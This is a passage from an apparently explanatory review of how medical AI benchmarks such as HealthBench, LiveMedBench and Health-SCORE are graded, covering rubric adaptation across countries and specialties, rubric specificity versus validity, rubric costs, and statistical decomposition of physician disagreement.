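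That figure, which may seem low, is not directly comparable with the 2025 estimate by Hisada and colleagues that only 39.1% of HealthBench's criteria were directly applicable in Japan. The counts behind the 2025 estimate add up to 5,000, one for each conversation, so they describe whole rubrics rather than single criteria. A rubric with a dozen criteria needs adjusting if even one of them does. The samples also differ, because the 2026 team chose mostly consultations that seemed to need changes.

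Many of the changes were substitutions, such as Japanese blood pressure categories for American ones. But in a case about cough syrup, which the team used to brief its physicians, the logic of the criterion had to change too, because changing only the drug's name would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

For 44 consultations, the conversation needed no changes, so Hisada and colleagues had the same automated grader mark the same AI replies with both the translated and the adapted criteria. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria with altered text, and on 25.5% of the criteria adapted specifically to Japan. Some of that is noise, since verdicts also changed on 7.3% of the criteria that were identical in both versions.

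The average scores hardly changed. On those 44 consultations, the mean rose by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could be chance, and across all 79 it rose by 0.027. Verdicts had changed in both directions, so much of the effect cancelled out. The two versions also ranked 18 models similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.817, meaning they agreed on the order of about 139 of the 153 pairs. The translated rubric would probably be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for checking whether a model gives safe advice in Japan.

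In the final review, the two physicians gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the adapted criteria, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Kappa was close to zero because they approved nearly everything. Their 68 objections fell on 65 different criteria, so they both objected to the same criterion at most three times. With so little overlap, they probably missed other faults or disagreed about what counts as a fault. Hisada and colleagues sensibly treat the 93.7% as a sign that the earlier drafting went well, not as a measure of the reviewers' reliability.

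When the physicians used the criteria to grade AI replies, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. They graded in the same session in which they reviewed the criteria, so a new panel with only the finished rubric might agree less. No physicians graded replies with the translated version, so it is unknown whether the adaptation made graders more consistent.

### When the grader changes with the language

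Comparisons between countries are much harder to interpret if the graders change along with the rubric's language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on 30 HealthBench cases in six languages. Both models scored lowest in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English and 0.68 in Swahili, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51 and 0.66.

An automated grader marked the English replies, while two human experts marked the replies in each of the other languages. Both models scored higher in Swahili than in English. The researchers concluded that the models' performance varied between languages, but more lenient grading by the humans is a likelier explanation than better medical advice in Swahili. When Hisada and colleagues used an automated grader for GPT-4.1's replies in Japanese, the model scored 0.446, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.479 in English.

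The translation can also affect the score. Two experts revised each translation in *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, and the revisions raised some scores and lowered others. A difference in scores between two languages may therefore come from the model, the grader or the translation.

### Three explanations for a low score

Comparisons between specialties raise similar doubts, even when one automated grader marks everything. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,756 real cases in 38 specialties from English and Chinese online medical communities. A small language model turned physicians' replies to these cases into 16,702 criteria, about six per case, and another model used them to grade answers. The best of the 38 models tested scored 39.2%.

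Models did relatively well in gastroenterology and emergency medicine but badly in dentistry and oral surgery, paediatric surgery, and allergy and immunology. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models have a "knowledge gap" in specialised fields because their training data contained less about those fields.

They may be right, but the cases could also be harder. The benchmark includes only discussions without images, so a dentist who would normally look at an X-ray may have to work from a patient's description of a sore jaw. The rubrics could also be stricter, since each one is based on what particular physicians happened to write. If oral surgeons tend to recommend one specific procedure, a model that suggests a reasonable alternative may earn almost nothing, while the same model will earn points easily in emergency medicine if physicians there tend to list basic steps that any competent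 reply would include.

Two physicians checked the criteria for 50 randomly chosen cases. One approved 91% of the criteria and the other 96%. That is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but the sample averaged little more than one case per specialty.

Yan and colleagues also argue that faulty cases do not explain the low scores, because different models failed on different cases, but the failures overlapped far more than they would have by chance. The paper compared the 100 worst cases for each of six models. When two models' lists were combined, an average of 24% of the cases were on both lists, which means the two lists shared about 39 cases. If the models had failed at random, the lists would have shared about 4. One would expect this overlap if the cases were hard, the rubrics were strict or the models all lacked the same knowledge.

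The error analysis gives only modest support to the idea of a knowledge gap. Missing or outdated knowledge accounted for 0% to 17% of failures among each model's worst cases, while failure to consider the patient's details accounted for 35% to 48%. The analysis does not break these figures down by specialty, so missing knowledge could still be the main problem in dentistry.

Better statistics can solve part of this problem. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to medical benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for 70% on a hard test than for 70% on an easy one. But a question gets a high difficulty estimate whenever most models score badly on it, whether because the case is hard, the rubric is strict or the models all lack the same knowledge.

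HealthBench's physicians showed no clear differences between specialties in how often they disagreed. This doesn't establish that scores are comparable across specialties, because two panels can be equally consistent and still differ in how strict they are.

### Separating the explanations with fixed answers

Suppose a model scores 60% on cardiology cases and 40% on dentistry cases, and each case has its own rubric. To find out why, the investigators collect three more sets of answers in each specialty:

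- **Polished answers.** Specialists who did not help to write the rubrics take as long as they need and consult any references they like. They revise each answer until their colleagues would send it to a patient unchanged.
- **Flawed answers.** The investigators copy the polished answers and delete one important warning from each.
- **Quick answers.** Other specialists answer the same cases in ten minutes without looking anything up.

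Graders then mark all of these together with the model's answers, without knowing who wrote which. If there were only one reason for the model's low score in dentistry, the results might look like this:

| Answers | Cardiology | Dentistry, if the rubrics are stricter | Dentistry, if the cases are harder | Dentistry, if the model is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
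| Flawed | 72% | 48% | 72% | 72% |
| Quick | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Model | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The polished answers are equally good in both specialties, however hard the cases were. If they score lower in dentistry, the marking must be stricter there. If the quick answers score lower in dentistry but the polished ones do not, the dental cases are harder. If only the model's score falls, the model is weaker at dentistry.

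Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose that in dentistry the polished answers score 75%, the flawed ones 60%, the quick ones 50% and the model 40%. The polished and flawed answers both score five-sixths of their cardiology marks, so the investigators divide the other two dentistry scores by five-sixths to put them on the cardiology scale. The quick answers rise to 60% and the model to 48%. Both are still a fifth below their cardiology scores. Since the model's score fell by the same proportion as the specialists', the model is no weaker at dentistry than at cardiology. Of its original 20-point drop, 8 points came from stricter marking and 12 from harder cases.

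The flawed answers' scores show which correction to use. If the dentistry rubrics took a flat 15 points off every answer instead of a sixth of its score, the flawed answers would score 57%, and the investigators would correct each dentistry score by adding 15 points instead of dividing.

This design depends on two judgments that cannot be made statistically. Someone has to decide that a polished dentistry answer is as good as a polished cardiology answer. Comparing the quick answers also requires assuming that the dentists are as good at dentistry as the cardiologists are at cardiology. The same problem would arise if anyone used the physicians' answers that Zheng and colleagues collected for ClinConsensus to compare specialties. If each specialty has its own panel, scores for the polished answers reflect the combined strictness of the rubric and the panel. Separating the two would require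 some graders to mark answers in both fields.

It is easier to show that an answer has a particular flaw than that it is good. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested rubrics by inserting known errors into AI replies, leaving the rest of each reply unchanged, and grading both versions. It found that the rubrics of established medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, could miss clinically important errors. Adding criteria aimed at those errors helped, but the new criteria also flagged some of the original replies. Either the new criteria were too harsh or the originals already contained mistakes, so specialists would need to check the originals before anyone used them to calibrate a rubric.

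## Can more specific criteria solve the problem?

Precise criteria are expensive to produce because each one fits few cases. Some researchers have tried to lower the cost by filtering a stock of yes-or-no criteria to suit each case, condensing many case-specific criteria into a reusable set, or having a language model write new criteria every time. Others have paid clinicians to write the criteria.

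Any of these might make graders more consistent, but that does not guarantee better grades.

### Agreement and validity

A grade is *valid* when it reflects what it is supposed to measure, which here is whether the answer would serve the patient well. More specific criteria can make graders agree more often but make their grades less valid.

In an invented case, a man with gout asks how to prevent further attacks. He mentions that he takes azathioprine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for Crohn's disease. A physician writes five criteria for the reply, which should recommend a drug that lowers uric acid, advise a low starting dose, warn that attacks may become more frequent at first, suggest blood tests for uric acid, and advise drinking less alcohol.

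The AI's reply does all five. It recommends allopurinol, the usual choice, and tells the man to keep taking his azathioprine as before. But allopurinol slows the breakdown of azathioprine, which can then build up and stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. Doctors who combine the two drugs cut the azathioprine dose sharply and check blood counts often.

Two graders mark all five criteria as met. The reply scores 100%, the graders agree perfectly, and both have applied the criteria correctly. If one of them spots the interaction, the rubric has no place to record it. With a generic item such as "Is this advice safe?", scored from 1 to 5, a gastroenterologist might have given the reply a 1 and a colleague who missed the interaction a 4. That disagreement would have lowered the study's reliability but also given the investigators a reason to recheck the reply.

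High agreement on a question of fact can also leave the graders' accuracy uncertain. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 HealthBench examples in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. All three gave the same verdict on 3,380 of them (66%). Suppose those shared verdicts were correct. If GPT-4.1 was also right about every other example, it was 100% accurate and the physicians were 78.5% accurate. If it was wrong about every other example, it was 66% accurate and the physicians about 88%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the agreement figures are the same in each, so only an independent check of the facts could narrow the range.

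### Yes-or-no criteria, filtered to the case

Graders who use scales often differ by a single point. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools that advise patients how urgently they need care, two clinicians rated 13 qualities from 1 to 6. They gave the same rating 48.7% of the time and were within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. A yes-or-no question removes the distinction between a 4 and a 5, which may never have meant much.

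Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues at Google built on this idea in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025). Their *Adaptive Precise Boolean rubrics* replace broad ratings with narrow yes-or-no questions and keep only those relevant to the case. They tested the method in metabolic health, so it still needs testing in a field that wasn't used to develop it.

Yes-or-no criteria don't by themselves make graders agree. In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, three clinicians judged 60 questions that GPT-4o had written for patients to ask about their laboratory tests. All three found every question clearly phrased. On "clinical validity", also a yes-or-no item, two approved 98% and 100% of the questions, but the third approved only 61%. For another model's questions, the approval rates were 100%, 97% and 43%. Graders have as much to decide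 when judging whether a question is "clinically valid" as when using a 5-point scale. Agreement also varied by criterion in the triage study, where the two clinicians gave identical ratings 90% of the time for medical jargon but only 25% of the time for the accuracy of the diagnosis.

Rubric authors therefore gain more from narrowing the question than from reducing the number of possible answers. "Tells the patient to reduce his azathioprine" is a narrow question that two graders would almost always answer alike. But a filter that classifies the man's message as a question about gout might discard this criterion as irrelevant because it concerns a Crohn's disease drug, and the dangerous reply would pass again.

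### A reusable set of criteria

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, tried to condense HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data, such as interpreting laboratory results or writing clinical notes. They used a language model to convert each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to group criteria that tested the same thing in different words. After tidying the groups by hand, they wrote 29 general criteria. For each new case, a model rates the relevance of all 29 from 1 to 5, and only those with high scores are used. An average of 11.5 remain, close to the 10.5 that physicians had written for each conversation.

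Combining specific criteria into a broader one works well for some failures. One HealthBench criterion checked for invented patient details and another for invented laboratory results, and both became part of a single rule against making up clinical information. That rule should carry over between specialties, because an invented potassium level is an error in all of them.

Medical content is harder to condense. One of the 29 criteria reads, "The response includes the appropriate follow-up plan and monitoring", which has the same weakness as the follow-up item that worked for eczema but not for arteritis. Ten of the 29 contain the word "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Another requires the answer to "provide a combination therapy", which makes sense for tuberculosis but little sense for a sore throat. The relevance filter might exclude that criterion where it doesn't apply, but it gives graders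 no way to determine which follow-up plan is appropriate.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues used the Health-SCORE criteria to train models or to instruct them, then had GPT-4.1 grade the models' replies against physicians' case-specific criteria. They did not compare Health-SCORE grades with physicians' grades of the same replies. Models trained with Health-SCORE did about as well on new health data conversations as models trained with the physicians' own criteria. GPT-5 scored 0.597 on these conversations when its prompt contained only the relevant Health-SCORE criteria, compared with 0.486 when it contained all 29.

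These results show that the criteria are good instructions for writing an answer. They are weaker evidence that the criteria are good for grading one, since a criterion can remind a capable model what to cover and still be too vague to grade with. The paper's claim that Health-SCORE matches the "evaluation quality" of human-written rubrics therefore goes beyond its experiments. The scoring is also cruder than HealthBench's, because every selected criterion counts for one point, so dangerous advice lowers a reply's score no more than long-windedness does.

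The team also tested the criteria on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 scenarios from 26 hospital departments. It has its own rubrics, which the team translated into English. Filtering raised GPT-5's score there from 0.491 to 0.568. This does test transfer to another dataset, but HealthBench's physicians also came from 26 specialties, and the results are not broken down by department. They therefore don't show how the criteria would perform in a specialty that contributed nothing to them.

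### Criteria written by a model

A language model can write a new rubric for every case, so the wording does not have to be reusable. The system in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) turns the patient's question into web searches of trusted medical sites, summarizes the evidence, and breaks the summary into single facts, including warnings and contraindications. Separately, it identifies what the user wants and what important information is missing. It drafts weighted criteria from the facts and this analysis, then checks the draft against the facts, fills gaps and removes unsupported items.

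The team first measured how many of the physicians' criteria the generated rubrics covered, using 254 HealthBench conversations and a Chinese benchmark drawn from clinical records. They then took good answers to medical questions, changed one critical fact in each, and counted how often a model using the rubric scored the original above the altered copy.

| Rubric | Physicians' criteria covered, English | Expert criteria covered, Chinese | Original scored above altered copy |
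|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 19% |
| Generic | 4% | 10% | 28% |
| Written by GPT-4o in one step | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| Written from retrieved evidence | 50% | 32% | 38% |

Specific rubrics clearly scored higher than the generic one on coverage, which measures how much a rubric resembles the physicians' rubrics. That is closer to measuring agreement than validity. A generated rubric gets no credit for including a vital warning that the physicians forgot, and it loses credit for omitting a point that only one physician cared about.

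The altered answers are a better test of validity because the researchers knew which answer was worse. Even with the best rubrics, 62% of the pairs tied. Some ties may have come from the model misapplying the criteria, but others would occur even if it applied every criterion correctly. For example, the gout reply would tie with a corrected copy that warned about azathioprine, because both would meet all five criteria.

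A further experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that how closely a rubric matches a physician's is partly separate from how well it catches errors. When they removed the component that works out what the user wants, coverage of the physicians' criteria fell from 41% to 27%. But the share of originals scored above their altered copies fell only from 51% to 48%, and the average gap between the two scores grew slightly. Many of the lost criteria probably concerned communication or missing context, which matter to patients but don't help detect a wrong fact.

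The system's lead over GPT-4o's one-step rubrics also shrank, from 9 percentage points of coverage on the English benchmark to 3 on the Chinese one. The generic rubric covered more of the Chinese criteria than of the English ones, so the Chinese criteria were not simply harder to match. The trusted websites may have suited Chinese practice less well, but the experiment did not test this or compare specialties.

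### Criteria written by clinicians

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 segments of medical encounters, 736 of them real. The study tested Hyperscribe, a system that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's chart. Its developer, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

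For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes produced by versions of Hyperscribe, and chose the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria, usually about five. A language model scored both notes three times with the rubric, which passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. A second clinician independently repeated the process. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed, and the researchers selected 1,646, two for each case.

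With these rubrics, the best note outscored the worst by a median of 82.9 percentage points. A large gap was almost guaranteed, because the clinicians had both notes in front of them when they wrote the criteria and the researchers discarded rubrics that failed to separate the two. The test is still useful because it confirms that a model can apply the rubric as its author intended, but it cannot show that the author noticed everything important. Requiring rubrics to separate the notes may also encourage trivial criteria when the notes are nearly equal. One clinician described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring rules.

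Comparing the two clinicians' rubrics is more informative. Both rubrics for a case were used to rank the same ten new notes. Across the first four versions of Hyperscribe, the median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two rankings was 0.47 to 0.57. Leaving ties aside, the rankings put roughly three in four pairs of notes in the same order. So two clinicians can read the same case and write rubrics that both pass the test, but that still often differ on which of two notes is better. Case-specific criteria had moved part of the disagreement from the people grading the notes to the people writing the rubrics.

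In the last three versions, the notes improved and the clinicians' correlation with each other fell to 0.38–0.43. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since at least a quarter of the scores had reached 100% and the remaining differences were small. They also had OpenAI's o3 model write a rubric for each case. The correlation between its rubrics and the clinicians' rose from 0.34–0.44 to 0.42–0.46. This was slightly higher than the clinicians' correlation with each other in two of the last three versions and equal to it in the other.

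The researchers argue that this was partly because the model-written rubrics got better. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and the study used it for every version of Hyperscribe, so the change must have come from the notes. Shah and colleagues make a stronger point when they caution that similar rankings do not make the two kinds of rubric clinically equivalent, because two rubrics can rank notes in the same order for different reasons.

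The method also has a gap like the one in the gout example. Every criterion begins with "Reward for" and carries positive points, so a false statement loses no points unless a criterion happens to cover it. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, a clinician called one part of a Hyperscribe note "near perfect" except that it had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. A rubric that rewarded only the correct contents of the visit could give that note full marks.

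The cases came from 35 specialty categories, mostly primary care, psychiatry and oncology, but neither paper reports how well the rubrics worked in each. The clinicians' comments suggest their usefulness varied. Behavioural health and oncology cases took longer, and treatment plans were especially hard to turn into criteria. One reviewer found that the rubrics "tended to be very generic", mostly when they dealt with treatment. Even clinicians writing a rubric for a single patient can use generic wording when the decision is complicated.

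### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional applies physician-written criteria to 525 conversations that medical professionals started. It has 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, compared with nearly ten in the original HealthBench. Some of these criteria combine several requirements, so the difference in content is smaller than the difference in count. Still, a shorter list can miss more errors.

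Physicians may also write rubrics that differ from how they practice. About 86% of the benchmark's clinical criteria have direct support in guidelines or similar documents, but large studies of actual care found that only about 55% to 60% of it followed guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid, who make this comparison, suspect that experts given an abstract grading task defer to documents instead of using their full experience. That could explain part of the gap, but doctors also depart from guidelines because they are busy or out of date, and a rubric should not copy those habits. The comparison doesn't distinguish departures that reflect good judgment from those that reflect poor practice.

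In *InclusionMed*, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,331 criteria and checkpoints from a collection of benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional, by what they tested. About 52% concerned medical accuracy and 9% concerned safety. Only 27 criteria, or 1%, concerned adapting advice to the patient's setting and available resources. On HealthBench Professional, ten leading models had their highest median pass rate, 79.7%, in that last category. Because so few criteria test this skill, the figure is weak evidence that the models' advice would suit a rural clinic without a scanner.

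The ten models also scored a median of 42.2 on conversations about diseases affecting several body systems and 58.7 on those about the nervous system. As with LiveMedBench's gaps between specialties, harder cases or stricter rubrics could explain the difference.

### What the criteria cost

Shah and colleagues give the clearest cost figures. Their clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, and produced about 3,100 rubrics that passed the test. Each rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes and cost $29.50, at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Because the study did not use all of these rubrics, the cost per case may be a fairer figure for planning. It was about $112, based on a total of $91,900 for 823 cases. The o3 model wrote its 823 rubrics for about $14, or 2 cents each.

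At the same rate, the 8 to 16 hours spent on each ClinConsensus case would cost $800 to $1,600. But those physicians wrote the case as well as its criteria, while the Hyperscribe clinicians started with a finished transcript. Chen and colleagues' system takes about 43 seconds and six language model calls per case. Health-SCORE needs no new criteria, but its developers condensed it from HealthBench, which physicians had to write first.

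Beyond the cost of writing the criteria, testing seven versions of Hyperscribe cost about $25,000 in computing, including $10,000 for scoring. A team that expects to test many versions can spread the cost of having clinicians write the criteria across all of them, but for a single study it may be cheaper to have clinicians grade the answers directly.

### Catching what the list leaves out

Rubric authors can reduce the risk from unlisted errors by adding a rule that covers the whole answer. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate long clinical answers on a limited budget, includes a scheme in which graders judge each sentence separately, and one incorrect sentence makes the whole answer incorrect. The gout reply would fail under this rule because the sentence about continuing azathioprine is wrong, even if no criterion covers it.

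The rule works less well for omissions. If the reply had recommended allopurinol and never mentioned azathioprine, a grader reading one sentence at a time might find nothing to mark as wrong. *CQA-Eval* grades risks more leniently, passing the whole answer on that measure if one sentence communicates a risk. A reply that warned about a rash but not about bone marrow suppression would pass.

It seems safest to combine specific criteria for foreseeable dangers with an open question about any other serious error or omission. Investigators should report the two separately, because graders will probably agree less on the open question, and an average would hide the few answers where that question made a difference. Even then, only a grader who knows that allopurinol and azathioprine interact can use the open question to fail the gout reply.

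## How much of a grade comes from the grader, and how much from the case?

Graders can disagree even when the criteria are precise. When OpenAI checked HealthBench's automated grader, two or more physicians judged whether each reply met a criterion, and they split on 22.5% of the cases. Some physicians may have been stricter than others, or they may have read particular replies differently. The cause matters for transfer because a new panel's strictness affects every reply it grades, while disagreements about particular replies tend to average out over many replies.

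### The parts of a score

A simple model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + response quality + criterion difficulty + grader severity + grader-by-case interaction + momentary variation

In symbols, when grader *g* marks reply *r* on criterion *c*:

X(g, r, c) = μ + q(r) + d(c) + s(g) + i(g, r, c) + e

A *case* here is one reply judged on one criterion. Every term after the mean can be positive or negative. A strict grader has a negative severity term, and a criterion that most replies fail has a negative difficulty term.

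Suppose graders mark replies from 0 to 10 and the average mark is 6. A reply to a parent about a toddler's fever is better than most (+1.5). The criterion is whether the reply gives clear warning signs, and most replies lose marks on it (-1). The grader is slightly strict with everyone (-0.5). This grader also once missed a case of meningitis and dislikes the reply's casual sentence about rashes, which the other graders don't mind (-1.5). Finally, the grader marks the reply at the end of a long session (-0.5). The reply gets 6 + 1.5 - 1 - 0.5 - 1.5 - 0.5 = 4.

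Nobody could work out those parts from the 4 alone. Investigators have to estimate them from patterns across many scores, and some patterns appear only if the study collected the right data:

| Term | What it looks like in the data | What a study needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Response quality | All the graders mark one reply higher than another | Several graders for each reply |
| Criterion difficulty | Most replies lose marks on the same criterion | A criterion that recurs across many replies |
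| Grader severity | One grader marks lower than the others on the same replies | Graders whose replies overlap |
| Grader-by-case interaction | One grader is out of line on one reply, and is out of line again on a second reading | The same grader marking the same reply twice |
| Momentary variation | A grader's mark changes on a second reading | The same grader marking the same reply twice |

Severity and interaction cause different kinds of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' writing with AI, explains them with generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such models. *Relative error* changes the order of the responses, while *absolute error* also includes anything that moves all the scores up or down. If every grader marks every response, severity adds only to the absolute error, so statistics that measure ordering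 cannot detect it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the severity of automated essay graders varied by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

The "quality" term is also not fully reliable, because it includes whatever the graders agree on, even shared mistakes. In *CQA-Eval*, physicians' answers to patients scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graders rated whole answers, but 0.99 when they rated single sentences. GPT-4's answers, which were longer on average, scored 0.92 and 0.98. The researchers suspect that graders rating whole answers confused length with correctness. If so, the model would treat the graders' shared bias toward longer answers as lower quality in the physicians' answers.

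### The HealthBench analysis

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all 60,896 of these pass-or-fail judgments, which covered 29,511 cases. Their main model estimates only two of the terms above, grader severity and criterion difficulty. Everything else goes into a remainder, the *residual*:

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
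| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Knowing which physician made a judgment does very little to help predict it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The criterion affects the grade more, because replies pass some criteria much more often than others. But it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. Disagreements were spread across nearly all the criteria, so replacing a few bad criteria would probably not prevent many of them.

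Disputes were also hard to predict from the text. A model that used simple features, such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording, did slightly better than guessing, and one that used numerical representations of the whole text's meaning did no better. Physicians split most often over borderline replies, but that finding is partly circular because the study measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, and that share is always 50% when two physicians split.

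Missing information was a more useful clue. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed over the replies:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
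| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Where information was missing, there were 0.39 disputed cases for every undisputed one, compared with 0.15 where there was no uncertainty. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 2.55.

This makes sense if physicians make different assumptions about what the user left out. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache and says nothing else. One physician imagines a healthy adult and passes a reply that says yes. Another thinks of kidney disease and fails the same reply for not asking about it. When the medical evidence is uncertain, the two may easily agree that a good reply should acknowledge the uncertainty.

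The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The three labels together explained only about 3% of the variation in disputes. The comparison also doesn't seem to hold the criterion fixed, so some of the difference could come from physicians using vaguer criteria for conversations with missing information. The interval around 1.01 is consistent with a modest effect of medical uncertainty in either direction.

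### Two weak tests of specialty

Borgohain and Mariathas also report that none of 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. These are the specialties a language model assigned to the cases, not the physicians' own, so the result doesn't show whether cardiologists grade more strictly than dermatologists.

An overall test found that the rate of disagreement among physicians varied by specialty (p = 0.005). For example, they disagreed on 25% of the 508 ophthalmology cases and 21% of the 6,011 family medicine cases. Comparing specialties in pairs is a weaker test, because after correcting for 300 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if it is large or the samples are very big. Vascular surgery had the highest rate of disagreement, 32%, but only 44 cases.

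In their other test, Borgohain and Mariathas looked at whether physicians disagreed less when a case fell within their own specialty, and found no effect. But the dataset does not record physicians' specialties, so they guessed each one from the kind of case that the physician graded most often. This is a rough guide because many physicians graded a wide mix, and Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that they could have missed a real effect.

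Most cases also had too few graders to tell whose grade was unusual. About 94% had exactly two, so nearly every disagreement was one against one. A third physician's grade would have shown which of the two was in the minority, and ten grades would have shown whether physicians were evenly divided or one disagreed with the rest.

### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as noise in physicians' judgment, made up of grader-by-case interaction and momentary variation. But their model has no term for the quality of the response. If one response sends a patient with chest pain to hospital and another tells the same patient to rest, every physician may pass the first and fail the second. That difference goes into the residual even though the physicians agree.

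The paper does not separate the effects of the grader and the case, but its figures allow a rough calculation. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance between two physicians' marks on a case is 0 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of it lies within cases.

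The other 39% lies between cases, where physicians agree that some deserve a pass and others don't. Criterion difficulty accounts for 15.8 points of that, leaving about 23% for other agreed differences between cases, chiefly how good the replies are. The full breakdown is roughly:

| Source | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|
| Criterion difficulty | 16% |
| Other differences between cases on which physicians agree | 23% |
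| Physician severity | 2% |
| Grader-by-case interaction and momentary variation | 59% |

So more than a quarter of the residual is agreement that the model could not capture, and physicians are less erratic than the 81.8% figure suggests. Borgohain and Mariathas's central conclusion still holds, because disagreement about particular cases is still about 24 times as large as severity.

The calculation is approximate, partly because the model also gives each physician the same strictness on every criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, the criterion's share roughly halved and the residual did not change. If the other half is due to the physicians, their strictness on particular criteria accounts for about 8% of the variance, more than three times the figure for overall strictness. The differences between cases that physicians agree on would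 then be closer to 31% than 23%, because the 61% within cases already includes physicians' strictness on particular criteria.

How much physicians agree also depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade the same AI answers to 200 questions from medical students' flashcards. Two physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. By Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, differences between answers accounted for about 60% of the variance in marks, compared with 39% for differences between cases in HealthBench.

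The physicians did not train together or discuss their grades, so coordination cannot explain the difference. But the questions were short and factual, and the graders saw a reference answer for each one. They could also abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and did so more often on harder questions, which would have removed some of the most likely disagreements.

### Would the same physician give the same mark again?

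No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the 59% in the breakdown cannot be divided between interaction and momentary variation. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that momentary variation could make up 20% to 40% of their residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. The study is a poor guide to HealthBench because atypia is notoriously difficult to diagnose and most AI replies are not borderline.

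Studies of AI text rarely test whether a grader would give the same answer the same grade twice. The six physicians in *CQA-Eval* each regraded six answers at the end, too few to support a conclusion. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), physicians assessed the same AI outputs again after two weeks, without access to their earlier choices. The gap made them less likely to repeat a choice from memory.

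A physician's inconsistency also limits agreement with other graders, because marks that change a great deal within two weeks are unlikely to match a colleague's closely.

### Why MedHELM's 0.43 is not comparable with HealthBench's 2.4%

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, a suite of 35 medical benchmarks. This measures nearly the opposite of the physician ICC of 2.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas report for HealthBench, though they compare the two and suggest that HealthBench's pass-or-fail format may explain why theirs is so much lower.

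An ICC is the share of variance that comes from a given source, so its meaning depends on the source. The HealthBench analysis measures the share that comes from the physician, so a high ICC would mean that physicians differ greatly in severity. MedHELM measures the share that comes from the text, so a high ICC means that clinicians agree about which texts are better. If every clinician marked perfectly, the HealthBench ICC would be 0 and the MedHELM ICC would be 1.

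MedHELM's figure also excludes severity by design. Before calculating the figure, Bedi and colleagues subtracted each clinician's average score from that clinician's scores and divided the results by the spread of those scores. Every clinician then has an average of 0, which removes differences in how strictly they grade overall. *Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine* makes the same adjustment.

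Extending the earlier ICC example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Grader A gives three replies 3, 4 and 5, and a second grader marks the same replies:

| Second grader's marks | Share of variance from severity | Consistency ICC for one grader |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 33% | 1 |
| 5, 2, 5 | 0% | 0 |

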